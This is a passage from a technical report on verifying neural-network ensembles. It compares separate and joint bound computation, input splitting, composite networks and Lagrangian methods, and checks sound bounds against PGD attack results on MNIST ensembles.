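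In both versions of the main example, each member's logit difference ranges over $[0, 2]$, so a method that uses only these ranges must return the same lower bound for both ensembles. The true minimum for the ensemble with two identical members is 0.500, so no sound method of this kind can return more than 0.500 for either ensemble.

Tighter softmax bounds therefore can't recover the missing 0.190. Recovering it requires bounds that preserve the dependence on the common input, such as CROWN's linear functions.

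### The dependency problem

The same loss occurs throughout interval arithmetic, the method behind interval bound propagation. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a short example. If $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$, interval subtraction puts $x - x$ in $[-1, 1]$, although the answer is always 0. This is called the dependency problem, and it occurs because interval arithmetic lets two operands that represent the same variable vary independently, as *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains.

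Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) show in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* how this can make a safety proof fail. In their example, a tiny network steers a drone using the distance $x$ to an intruder (4 to 6) and the angle of approach $y$ (1 to 5). Two hidden units compute $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by $[0, 22]$, which is too loose to prove that the steering angle stays below 20, even though the output equals $x + 2y$ and so lies between 6 and 16.

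Treating dependent quantities as independent can loosen an ensemble's bounds at two levels. Inside a member, the hidden units depend on the same input, and linear relaxation and branching reduce the resulting slack. Across members, averaging separate bounds is an interval sum of $M$ terms that all depend on $x$. A perfect verifier for single networks would eliminate the slack inside members but not across them. Interval arithmetic is exact for a continuous expression in which each variable appears only once, so averaging loses nothing under the maximum norm when the members use separate parts of the input.

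In the main example, if member A's probability is plotted on one axis and member B's on the other, the point moves along a curve from (0.500, 0.881) through (0.731, 0.731) to (0.881, 0.500) as $x$ goes from −1 to 1. Separate analysis replaces this curve with the square that encloses it, and the averaged lower bound comes from the square's corner at (0.500, 0.500), which is far from the curve. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* uses the name "wrapping effect" for the accuracy lost by putting a box around a set of another shape.

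Wang and colleagues point out that the dependency error shrinks as the range narrows, so splitting the input region also helps here when there are few inputs. Splitting the main example at $x = 0$ raises the averaged lower bound from 0.500 to 0.616 in both halves.

### Impossible combinations in tree ensembles

The shared-input gap is easiest to see in ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether $x$ is at most 5, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani give an example of two trees, one of which tests whether $x \le 0$ and the other whether $x \le 5$. Suppose the leaves hold these probabilities for some class:

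| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Inputs that reach both leaves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (if $x \le 0$) | 0.9 (if $x \le 5$) | $x \le 0$ | 0.55 |
| 0.2 (if $x \le 0$) | 0.3 (if $x > 5$) | None | 0.25 |
| 0.8 (if $x > 0$) | 0.9 (if $x \le 5$) | $0 < x \le 5$ | 0.85 |
| 0.8 (if $x > 0$) | 0.3 (if $x > 5$) | $x > 5$ | 0.55 |

Averaging the trees' minima gives a lower bound of 0.25. The trees can't all reach their minima on the same input, because no number is both at most 0 and greater than 5. The ensemble's output therefore never goes below 0.55, which is 0.30 above the averaged bound.

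An exact method must determine which combinations of leaves are possible. With 25 trees of depth 10, there can be up to $2^{250}$ of them, about $10^{75}$. VoTE, the tool of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, drops a combination as soon as the tests along its paths contradict each other. For a random forest of this size with six input variables, trained to predict vehicle collisions, VoTE took 286 seconds to check the regions around 3,000 test inputs. At depth 20, it took 42 minutes. To check only whether the outputs stay within given limits, VoTE tries the averaged bounds first and starts the exact search only if they fail.

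Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, close the gap in stages. They start with the separate bound, whose upper limit is the sum of the largest leaf value in each tree. Then they merge the trees into small groups and keep only the combinations of leaves in each group that some input can reach. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, and if every pair of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common point, so checking pairs is enough. The bound is exact once all the trees are in one group, but getting that far can take exponential time.

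A single round of merging can be enough. For trees trained to be robust on a particle-physics data set, merging in groups of four certified an average radius of 0.0063 in 1.4 seconds per input. This radius is 75% of the exact one, which takes about an hour per input to compute. When the task was telling handwritten 2s from 6s, merging in groups of four reached 98% of the exact radius.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) object in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that merging stalls after a few rounds, because each round is exponentially harder than the one before. Their program, Veritas, builds combinations one tree at a time. For each combination, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest compatible leaf value from each remaining tree. Before Veritas chooses any leaf, this total is the separate bound. The highest total among the unfinished combinations is a sound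 upper bound at every stage and never rises, so the search can stop at any time.

These methods don't transfer directly to neural networks. A ReLU network also divides the input space into pieces, but there are usually far more of them, and the probabilities still vary within each piece. The pieces also have slanted sides, so checking that each pair overlaps is no longer enough, because three triangles can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point.

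## Tightening the bound by analysing the members together

Joint analysis constrains all the members to the same input before computing the worst case, which closes some or all of the shared-input gap. The least demanding method takes hardly more computation than separate analysis, while the most demanding works only for small ensembles. The methods can be tested on the earlier two-member example, which has two classes, an input $x$ between −1 and 1, and logit differences $1+x$ and $1-x$. The ensemble's probability for class 1 stays in [0.690, 0.731], but separate analysis gives only [0.500, 0.881].

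### Adding linear functions before minimising

Back-substitution turns each member's bound into a linear function of the input. Separate analysis minimises each of these functions over the region and averages the minima. It is better to average the functions and minimise once:

1. Bound each member's logit differences over the region.
2. Replace softmax by a linear function of the logits that lies below the class's probability within those limits, such as a tangent plane to one of the convex lower bounds.
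3. Back-substitute through the member's layers until only the input is left. This gives $f_m(x_0+\Delta) \ge c_m + a_m\cdot\Delta$.
4. Average the constants and the coefficients over the members.
5. Minimise the averaged function over the region with the dual-norm formula.

Let the members have nonnegative weights $w_m$ that sum to one (in an ordinary ensemble, each is $1/M$). Then

$$\sum_m w_m c_m - \varepsilon\,\Bigl\lVert \sum_m w_m a_m\Bigr\rVert_q \;\ge\; \sum_m w_m c_m - \varepsilon\sum_m w_m\lVert a_m\rVert_q .$$

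The left side is the joint bound, and the right side is the bound from analysing the members separately with the same linear functions. Since the weights are nonnegative, the triangle inequality gives $\lVert\sum_m w_m a_m\rVert_q \le \sum_m w_m\lVert a_m\rVert_q$, and multiplying by $-\varepsilon$ reverses the direction. Adding the linear functions first therefore never makes the bound worse, and the improvement is their shared-input gap.

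In the test case, both logit differences range over $[0, 2]$. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is concave for positive $d$, so its chord lies below it and its tangents lie above it. The chord over $[0,2]$ is $0.5 + 0.190\,d$. Substituting the two logit differences gives

$$p_1^{A} \ge 0.690 + 0.190\,x, \qquad p_1^{B} \ge 0.690 - 0.190\,x.$$

The $x$ terms cancel in the average, leaving a lower bound of 0.690. For the upper bound, the tangent at $d=1$ gives $0.731 + 0.197\,x$ and $0.731 - 0.197\,x$, which average to 0.731. Two straight lines per member are enough to recover the exact range.

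The lines that give the tightest bounds for individual members may give a loose bound for the ensemble. The tangent at $d = 2$ gives each member its exact maximum of 0.881, but averaging these tangents gives an upper bound of 0.776 for the ensemble. The tangent at $d = 1$ gives each member a looser bound of 0.928 but gives the ensemble a tighter one of 0.731. A verifier that optimises the slopes of its relaxations, as α-CROWN does, should therefore optimise them for the ensemble's bound rather than for each member's.

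Linear bounds on the sigmoid are not always exact. For example, if two members have logit differences $x$ and $-x$, their average probability is 0.5 at every input. The sigmoid is convex below zero and concave above it, so no straight line can match it on both sides. The best linear bounds give [0.495, 0.505], which is still much tighter than the [0.269, 0.731] obtained by analysing the members separately.

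Zhang and colleagues use the same addition for weighted ensembles, to bound averages of rescaled logit margins. The members can have different architectures because every member's coefficients refer to the same input values. The dual-norm formula allows a perturbation to push a pixel below 0 or above 1, which can't happen in a real image. They found that giving each pixel its own permitted interval typically reduced the verified error (the share of images without a certificate) by 1–2% on MNIST.

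Separate analysis with linear relaxation already computes all the linear functions, so the only extra work is averaging $M$ vectors. For five members and a CIFAR image, these contain 15,360 coefficients per claim. Averaging does not remove the slack inside each member. If the members are identical copies, nothing cancels, and a branch-and-bound search on each member separately would give a tighter bound. One can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

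### One convex programme with a shared input

Back-substitution uses a single lower line for each unstable ReLU. A convex solver can impose several constraints on the same unit at once and find out which of them matter at the ensemble's worst input. Wei and colleagues formulated such a programme (an optimisation problem) for deep ensembles. To bound the true class's averaged probability from below, it takes the following form:

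$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \frac1M\sum_m p_y^{(m)}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon && \text{for every input value } i,\\
& z = W h + b && \text{for every affine layer of every member},\\
& h \ge 0,\quad h \ge z,\quad h \le \tfrac{u}{u-l}(z-l) && \text{for every unstable ReLU},\\
& L_k(z^{(m)}) \le p_k^{(m)} \le U_k(z^{(m)}) && \text{for every class and member},\\
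& \textstyle\sum_k p_k^{(m)} = 1,\quad p_k^{(m)} \ge 0 && \text{for every class and member}.
\end{aligned}$$

The variables $z$ and $h$ are the values before and after a ReLU, and every member's first layer receives the same $x$. Stable ReLUs are already linear. The limits $l$ and $u$ come from running CROWN on each member beforehand, and $L_k$ and $U_k$ are the softmax bounds described earlier. The constraints define a convex set that contains all the values the real ensemble can produce for inputs in the region, so the minimum is a sound bound.

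The three constraints on an unstable ReLU form a triangle around its graph. The first two imply any lower line with a slope between 0 and 1. The programme is therefore at least as tight as adding linear functions, for any choice of these slopes, if both methods use the same limits on hidden units and the same softmax bounds.

Each class requires only one softmax bound. The programme pushes the true class's probability down and the others up, so $L_k$ is enough for the true class and $U_k$ for the rest. Wei and colleagues also include the constant bounds, which help considerably with the older linear softmax bounds.

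The sum-to-one constraints let an upper bound on one class improve the lower bound on another. In the test case, the exponential-reciprocal lower bound on class 1 gives 0.638 for the ensemble. Adding the log-sum-exp upper bound on class 2 and the constraint $p_1 + p_2 = 1$ raises this to 0.665. This is well above the 0.500 from separate analysis but below the 0.690 that the chords gave with much less computation. The logit differences in this example are linear and need no relaxation, so the loss comes entirely from the softmax bounds, which fall below the sigmoid in the middle of the interval. With two classes and logit differences that don't change sign, the chord or tangents of the sigmoid itself are worth adding as further constraints.

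This programme is enough for the negative log-likelihood, but the Brier score requires one more step, since maximising its squares is not a convex problem. Wei and colleagues replace each square by its chord. If the averaged probability $\bar p_k$ lies between $\underline p_k$ and $\overline p_k$, then

$$\bar p_k^{\,2} \le (\underline p_k + \overline p_k)\,\bar p_k - \underline p_k\,\overline p_k.$$

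Expanding $(1-\bar p_y)^2$ as $1 - 2\bar p_y + \bar p_y^{\,2}$ and inserting the chords gives an affine upper bound (a linear function plus a constant):

$$\mathrm{Brier} \;\le\; 1 - 2\bar p_y + \sum_k(\underline p_k+\overline p_k)\,\bar p_k - \sum_k \underline p_k\,\overline p_k.$$

The solver then maximises the right-hand side under the same constraints.

The chord is too high by at most $(\overline p_k-\underline p_k)^2/4$ for each class. Wei and colleagues take the end points $\underline p_k$ and $\overline p_k$ from averaged constant bounds, so the shared-input gap also affects the chord. In the test case, the error can reach 0.036 per class with the separate interval [0.500, 0.881], but only 0.0004 with the true interval [0.690, 0.731]. One could therefore run the joint programme on each class's probability first and use the results to draw better chords, which would require up to $2K$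 extra programmes.

Wei and colleagues ran their programmes with general-purpose software. On ensembles of five small networks for handwritten digits, analysing the members together took two to three times as long as analysing them separately. The solver did not converge with the exponential-reciprocal upper bound, so they used the log-sum-exp bound instead.

### Splitting the input region

Separate bounds are tighter on a small region because the members' worst inputs can't be far apart. One can therefore cut the region into pieces, average the members' bounds on each piece, and take the lowest average. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes this as a form of branch and bound in which each split cuts a piece of the input region in two, instead of fixing the state of a ReLU.

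In the test case, equal pieces and exact bounds on each member give the following results:

| Pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.806 |
| 4 | 0.659 | 0.774 |
| 8 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| 16 | 0.684 | 0.743 |
| True range | 0.690 | 0.731 |

With four pieces, the lower bound comes from the worst piece, which is $[-1, -0.5]$ or its mirror image. On $[-1, -0.5]$, member A's lowest probability is 0.500 and member B's is 0.818, so the bound is their average, 0.659. After the first few cuts, doubling the number of pieces roughly halves the slack.

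The pieces need not be equal in size. To prove that the probability stays above 0.67, the procedure first makes four pieces. The middle two have a bound of 0.677, so they need no further cutting. The outer two have a bound of 0.659, which is too low, and cutting each in half gives bounds of 0.676 and 0.690. The proof therefore needs six pieces, compared with eight if they were all equal.

Boetius and colleagues note that even plain interval arithmetic gives a complete method when combined with repeated halving of the input region. The same reasoning applies to an ensemble, because the shared-input gap on a piece is at most $(1-1/M)$ times the members' average range there, and this range shrinks to zero as the piece shrinks.

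The number of pieces is the problem. Suppose that the members are linear and that member $m$ has the coefficient $a_{m,i}$ on input value $i$. On a piece that extends by $r_i$ in each direction along input $i$, the gap under the maximum norm is

$$\sum_i r_i\,g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac1M\sum_m |a_{m,i}| - \Bigl|\frac1M\sum_m a_{m,i}\Bigr|.$$

A cut across input $i$ halves only the term for that input. A single cut halves the gap if one input causes all of it, but if 100 pixels contribute equally, halving the gap requires cutting across all of them. Cutting every piece across one more pixel doubles the number of pieces, so this can take $2^{100}$ pieces, or about $10^{30}$. Halving the ranges of all 3,072 input values of a CIFAR image would take about $10^{925}$ pieces.

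For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, cutting each input range into four gives 1,024 pieces, which is manageable. For images, adding linear functions is a better way to remove the same gap, since it needs no cuts when the members are linear. The two methods also work together, because smaller pieces leave fewer unstable ReLUs and shorter stretches of sigmoid, which makes the added linear functions tighter on each piece.

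### One composite network

The most thorough approach is to merge the members into one network and give it to a complete verifier. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* describes the construction, in which a single input layer feeds every member. The members have no connections between them, and their output layers together form one hidden layer. A new final layer computes the average, giving each member a weight of $1/M$. For a claim about the margin, the final layer can compute $\bar p_j - \bar p_k$ directly, and the verifier checks whether this difference is always positive.

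The composite's first weight matrix stacks the members' first matrices vertically. Each later matrix has the members' matrices as blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Back-substitution through the averaging layer then adds the members' linear functions, so CROWN on the composite network is the same calculation as adding them by hand, provided that the relaxations are the same.

The composite improves on separate analysis when the verifier branches. Each case of a split on a unit of member A also restricts the shared input, which can tighten the bounds on the other members, whereas in separate analysis the split helps only with member A. Suppose the verifier splits the test case on whether member A's logit difference is below 1. If it is, then $x < 0$, so member B's logit difference exceeds 1 and its probability exceeds 0.731.

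Many complete verifiers accept only piecewise linear functions, which excludes softmax. Marabou, a verifier based on logical constraint solving, does not support it. Kovács and colleagues therefore remove the softmax layers, give the members the same input variables, and sum the logits. The result applies only to ensembles that average logits.

With two classes, one can instead approximate the sigmoid with straight line segments, as Athavale and colleagues do for single networks. If the approximation error is at most 0.005 for each member, it is also at most 0.005 for their average. Subtracting 0.005 from the lower bound computed this way gives a sound lower bound for the real ensemble.

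A more general solution is to keep softmax and branch on it. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended α,β-CROWN to branch on functions such as the sigmoid, multiplication and division. A ReLU has an obvious split point at zero, but curved functions generally don't, so the paper's method, GenBaB, looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It computes these points once per model and stores them in a table. The improvement was largest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, GenBaB raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%.

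Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks including vision transformers, which contain softmax functions. An ensemble's final layers use the same operations (exponentials, sums and divisions), so GenBaB looks like the most natural tool for averaged probabilities. A curved function always leaves a little slack in the bound after any finite number of splits, so the search can get arbitrarily close to the true minimum but may not reach it. This is enough to settle any claim that doesn't hold with exact equality.

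The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The composite is about $M$ times as large as one member, and the worst-case difficulty of verification grows exponentially with size. If five members have 20 unstable ReLUs each, five separate searches involve at most $5 \times 2^{20}$ final cases, or about five million, while a joint search can involve $2^{100}$. Good bounds prune most of these cases, but the joint search must handle combinations that never arise in separate ones. Computing even the initial bounds can be needlessly slow. Back-substitution takes time proportional to the cube of the layer width, so a program that doesn't skip the zero blocks does $M^3$ times the work of one member instead of $M$ times, which for five members is 125 times instead of 5.

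Mixed-integer programming offers another exact route for the ReLU part. It gives each unstable ReLU a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1, depending on whether the unit is off or on. With $z$ for the unit's input and $h$ for its output, the constraints are

$$z \le h \le z - l\,(1-s), \qquad 0 \le h \le u\,s.$$

*Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks* (Wang, Lozano and colleagues, 2021) uses this formulation for ensembles that average the outputs of several regression networks, each returning a single number. The solver begins by letting $s$ take fractional values, and loose limits then allow large errors in a unit's output. If $l = -20$ and $u = 10$, a unit with input −5 can have output 5 when $s = 0.5$. Tightening $l$ to −5 forces the output to its correct value of 0.

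Exact methods can differ greatly in speed on the same problem. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) compares integer programming with a logical constraint solver on a different question, whether an attacker who picks perturbations at random can fool an ensemble. The logical solver ran out of time on 15 problems with three classifiers each and images of at most 10 by 10 pixels. Integer programming solved all 15, taking between 0.3 seconds and 12 minutes on each.

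### Multipliers on copies of the input

It is possible to keep the members in separate computations and still make them take account of each other. Give each member its own copy of the input, and add a linear term $\lambda_m\cdot x$ to its output. If the vectors $\lambda_m$ sum to zero, these terms cancel whenever all the copies are equal, so

$$\min_x \frac1M\sum_m f_m(x) \;=\; \min_x \frac1M\sum_m \bigl(f_m(x)+\lambda_m\cdot x\bigr) \;\ge\; \frac1M\sum_m \min_x \bigl(f_m(x)+\lambda_m\cdot x\bigr).$$

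The $\lambda_m$ are Lagrange multipliers, which penalise disagreement between the copies instead of requiring them to agree. Every choice of multipliers that sums to zero gives a sound bound, and setting them all to zero gives the bound from analysing the members separately. The right-hand side consists of $M$ independent problems, each the size of one member, so $M$ machines can solve them at the same time.

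The multipliers can be improved iteratively. Each iteration solves all the problems, computes the mean $\bar x$ of the members' worst inputs $x^m$, and adds a small multiple of $x^m - \bar x$ to each $\lambda_m$. This penalises each member's previous worst input relative to $\bar x$, and the multipliers still sum to zero. The iterations end when the bound stops rising.

In the test case, the worst input is initially −1 for member A and 1 for member B. After a step of size 0.1, member A minimises $\sigma(1+x) - 0.1x$ and member B minimises $\sigma(1-x) + 0.1x$. Both minima are 0.600, up from 0.500. When the multipliers reach ∓0.190, each member's objective is lowest at both ends of the region, and the bound is 0.690, which is exact. The value 0.190 is the slope of the chord from the first method.

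If each member has a linear lower bound with coefficients $a_m$, and $\bar a$ is the average of these coefficients, then the multipliers $\lambda_m = \bar a - a_m$ give a bound at least as good as the one from adding the linear bounds, provided that each member's problem is solved exactly. These values are therefore a good starting point. But multipliers, like linear bounds, can leave a gap. For the pair with logit differences $x$ and $-x$, even the best multipliers give a lower bound of 0.495 instead of 0.5, and only splitting can close the remaining gap.

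Wang, Lozano and colleagues applied this idea to ensembles, though not to softmax probabilities. They looked for the input with the highest average output, such as the concrete mixture with the greatest predicted strength. Their algorithm first tries to solve the composite integer programme for up to three minutes. If it doesn't succeed, it switches to multipliers and splits the input region along the input whose copies differ most between members. Once all the input ranges in a piece are narrow enough, it returns to the composite programme for that piece. To find starting multipliers in less than a second, it fixes the on/off states of all the ReLUs. This shortcut can't make the bound unsound, because any multipliers give a valid bound.

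They tested 144 problems with three or five networks, each with two or four hidden layers of 20 or 40 units. Within an hour, their algorithm solved 97 of them and an adapted single-network method solved 56. Much of this advantage came from better limits on hidden units, since many of the problems never reached the multiplier stage. For ten problems that reached it and that the algorithm eventually solved, the average gap between the upper bound and the best solution found fell from 33% before the switch to multipliers to 11% just after it. On one test function the gap fell from 64% to 1%, but on another it rose from 9% to 13% because the switch discarded the solver's earlier progress.

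The largest ensembles were still too hard. For five networks, each with four hidden layers of 40 units, trained to predict wine quality from 11 measurements, the remaining distance after an hour was 89%. The algorithm had examined an average of only three pieces of the input region.

Verifiers for single networks use multipliers similarly, but between layers. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* explains the construction, which makes two copies of each hidden value and uses a multiplier to penalise the difference between them. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) showed in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that such bounds suit graphics processors and remain valid if the computation stops early. The same is true of bounds that use multipliers between members, because they need only a sound lower bound on each member's problem rather than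 an exact solution.

Nobody seems to have published a version for averaged softmax probabilities, although the necessary methods exist. Each member requires a bound on a probability plus a linear function of the input, which CROWN can compute once softmax has a linear bound. A complete verifier could then refine each member's bound separately, so the number of cases would add across members instead of multiplying.

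## Measuring how loose a bound is

Joint analysis tightens a bound, but one can't tell from the new bound alone how loose it still is. Comparing the bound with the result of an attack on the ensemble gives an estimate.

### Attack, joint bound and separate bound

Take a quantity for which high values are bad, such as the negative log-likelihood, and fix an input and a radius. The measurement needs three numbers:

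1. $A$, the highest value that an attack on the whole ensemble finds in the region.
2. $J$, the upper bound from joint analysis.
3. $S$, the upper bound from separate analysis with the same relaxations.

The true maximum lies between the attack's value and the joint bound:

$$A \;\le\; \max_x g(x) \;\le\; J \;\le\; S.$$

Averaging over test images preserves this order, so one can report the mean of each number. The inequalities reverse for a quantity that should stay high, such as the probability of the correct class.

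The difference $J-A$ is the joint bound's slack plus the attack's shortfall, which is the distance from $A$ to the true maximum. If the difference is small, $J$ and $A$ are both close to the true maximum, but a large difference could come from a loose bound, a weak attack or both, and the two numbers don't show which. The shared-input gap doesn't contribute, because the attack and the joint bound both give every member the same input.

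The difference $S-J$ equals the shared-input gap plus the members' average slack minus the joint bound's slack, so it can overestimate or underestimate the gap. Both happen in the earlier example with logit differences $1+x$ and $1-x$. For the upper bound, the true gap is 0.150. Tangents at $d=1$ give a separate bound of 0.928 and a joint bound of 0.731, which differ by 0.197 because the tangents' errors also cancel in the joint analysis. For the lower bound, the true gap is 0.190. The convex programme with exponential-reciprocal bounds gives a joint bound of 0.638, only 0.138 above the separate bound of 0.500.

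Attacking the members one at a time gives firmer limits on the gap. Let $a$ be the average of the highest values found when each member faces its own attack. For a linear quantity such as a probability, the gap at the upper end satisfies

$$a - J \;\le\; \frac1M\sum_m \max_x f_m(x) - \max_x \bar f(x) \;\le\; S - A.$$

In the example, perfect attacks and exact bounds give $a = S = 0.881$ and $A = J = 0.731$, so both limits equal 0.150. For an ensemble of five, this calculation requires five extra attacks, which usually take far less time than the proofs.

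### Making the attack strong enough

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, and moves the input back into the region whenever it leaves. Softmax can hinder this search. With two classes, the slope of a probability with respect to its logit difference is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. A very confident member therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the average, even if a modest change to the input would change its prediction.

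*Strength in Numbers* (2018), a paper on adversarially trained ensembles, addressed this problem by removing softmax from the attack. For a given member, its loss function is the true class's logit minus the highest rival logit, which doesn't flatten out as the member grows more confident. It also kept doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy under attack stopped falling. To measure slack, one can run attacks with several loss functions, compute the actual score at every input the attacks find, and keep the highest.

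Running an attack for too few steps can make an ensemble look more robust than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a 2019 defence that trains an ensemble to be diverse, intended to make adversarial inputs harder to find. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) recounts that a later evaluation used more iterations and found the defence less robust than people had thought. Comparing a sound bound with the original attack would therefore have overestimated how loose the bound was.

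Even a long attack can fail to find a counterexample that exists. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a set of competition problems with counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. On such a problem, $J-A$ could be large even if the joint bound were exact.

The choice of radius matters too. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which compares PGD values with proved bounds on single networks, notes that verification is only necessary at radii where the attack hasn't already refuted the claim. Slack at larger radii doesn't matter for a yes-or-no claim. In the paper's tests with Euclidean perturbations, α-CROWN's bounds were extremely loose in almost all cases, especially on the larger networks.

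### Five small networks for handwritten digits

Wei and colleagues report the fullest measurements for averaged probabilities. Their main ensemble has five networks for MNIST, each with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs and a test accuracy of about 94.5%. They took the first 100 test images and let every pixel change by up to 2, 3 or 4 of 256 brightness levels. For each image they bounded the worst negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the worst Brier score with the joint convex programme, then repeated the analysis one network at a time.

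The table shows averages over the 100 images. "Linear" refers to the older linear softmax bounds, "ER" to the exponential-reciprocal lower bound and "LSE" to the shifted log-sum-exp lower bound. The ER and LSE columns both use the log-sum-exp upper bound.

| Score, radius | Attack | Joint, linear | Joint, ER | Joint, LSE | Separate, linear | Separate, ER | Separate, LSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
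| NLL, 2/256 | 0.202 | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.251 | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| NLL, 3/256 | 0.285 | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.435 | 0.436 |
| NLL, 4/256 | 0.407 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.690 | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Brier, 2/256 | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Brier, 3/256 | 0.073 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.234 | 0.245 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier, 4/256 | 0.104 | 0.417 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.412 | 0.412 |

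Without perturbation, the negative log-likelihood is 0.105, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.90 for the true class. At a radius of 4/256, the attack lowers this probability to 0.67. The joint bound guarantees at least 0.50, and the separate bound guarantees at least 0.49.

Joint analysis therefore removes only a small part of the gap between the separate bound and the attack's value. In the LSE columns at 2/256, this gap is 0.061 for the negative log-likelihood, and joint analysis reduces it by 0.012, or 20%. At 4/256, it reduces a gap of 0.305 by 0.022, or 7%. For the Brier score at 4/256, it reduces the gap by 3%.

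Relaxation probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. The programme relaxes every unstable ReLU and never branches. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that even the best layer-by-layer relaxation of this kind doesn't give tight bounds for single ReLU networks. The softmax bounds add more slack. The attack may also have missed the worst-case input, and its step and restart counts aren't reported. The whole ensemble has only 100 ReLUs, so a branch-and-bound search would be worth trying and could show how much of the gap comes from relaxation.

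The attack on the Brier score looks especially doubtful. At 2/256, the joint bound on the negative log-likelihood is 0.146 above the unperturbed score, and the attack achieves 0.097 of this rise, or 66%. On the same networks and images, the bound on the Brier score is 0.083 above the unperturbed score of 0.048, and the attack achieves only 0.013 of this rise, or 16%. Some of this discrepancy may come from the chords that replace the squares in the Brier bound, but the attack may also have missed much worse inputs. An easy check would be to compute the Brier score at the inputs that the attack on the negative log-likelihood found.

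### An extra loss in the separate scores

The separate figures do not isolate the loss from letting members have different inputs, because Wei and colleagues averaged the members' worst-case scores instead of their probability bounds. Both scores are convex, so averaging them adds a loss unrelated to whether the members share an input. In the earlier example of two networks with lower bounds of 0.9 and 0.5, this added loss was about 0.04, more than three times the 0.012 gap between the separate and joint LSE bounds at 2/256.

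The Brier bound loses a little more tightness because each chord's error grows with the square of the interval's width. If two members have intervals of width 0.1 and 0.3 for a class, their chord errors can average 0.0125, while the error for the averaged interval is at most 0.01. Convexity also affects measures of how far a prediction moves between two inputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proves that, for suitable distance measures, an ensemble's prediction moves no further than its members' predictions do on average, but doesn't measure the difference.

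The gain from sharing the input may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. But in the ER columns at 2/256, the separate and joint bounds differ by only 0.002. Convexity and separate inputs can each only raise the separate score, so neither can account for more than 0.002 there. The separate score is 0.263 in both the ER and LSE columns, so the members' bounds are probably similar, and convexity probably explains little of the 0.012 difference in the LSE columns.

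Even so, the 0.012 figure does not measure the shared-input gap, because the gap depends only on the networks and the region, while the measured difference varies with the bounds used. At 2/256, it is 0.005 with linear bounds, 0.002 with ER and 0.012 with LSE. One likely reason is that separate analysis pushes each member towards an extreme of its own range, where the curved bounds are close to the true softmax. A shared input keeps some members away from their extremes, so the bounds' accuracy in the middle of the range matters more. Numerical error may also contribute, since the solver returns approximate optima, and the paper mentions that adding constant bounds can improve their precision.

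### What the extra computing time bought

The run times are averages per image on one processor. The bounds in this table are for the negative log-likelihood of the same MNIST ensemble.

| Analysis | Seconds | Bound at 2/256 | Bound at 4/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, linear | 3.4 | 0.270 | 0.732 |
| Joint, linear | 10.9 | 0.265 | 0.726 |
| Separate, LSE | 42.5 | 0.263 | 0.712 |
| Joint, LSE | 92.4 | 0.251 | 0.690 |

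Separate analysis took about a third as long as joint analysis when both used linear softmax bounds, and a little under half as long when both used nonlinear ones. The slowest analysis took 27 times as long as the fastest, and narrowed the gap between the bound and the attack's result by 28% at 2/256 and 13% at 4/256.

Wei and colleagues caution that their general-purpose software takes time to convert each problem into a standard form, so the times show only that the programmes are tractable. The ratios also do not apply to adding the members' linear functions, which takes hardly any longer than analysing the members separately.

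### A larger ensemble with tighter bounds

A second MNIST ensemble has five networks with three hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. These networks reach about 98% accuracy, and their training included PGD attacks. The joint bounds below use the nonlinear softmax bounds. The ER and LSE versions gave identical results, and the linear version gave bounds 1–5% higher.

| Radius | NLL, attack | NLL, joint bound | Brier, attack | Brier, joint bound |
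|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/256 | 0.0196 | 0.0210 | 0.0058 | 0.0066 |
| 3/256 | 0.0222 | 0.0257 | 0.0071 | 0.0092 |
| 4/256 | 0.0252 | 0.0326 | 0.0085 | 0.0135 |
| 5/256 | 0.0286 | 0.0430 | 0.0098 | 0.0207 |
| 6/256 | 0.0325 | 0.0585 | 0.0113 | 0.0321 |

At 2/256, the joint bound on the negative log-likelihood is 0.0014 above the attack's value. For the small ensemble, the gap was 0.049, about 35 times as large.

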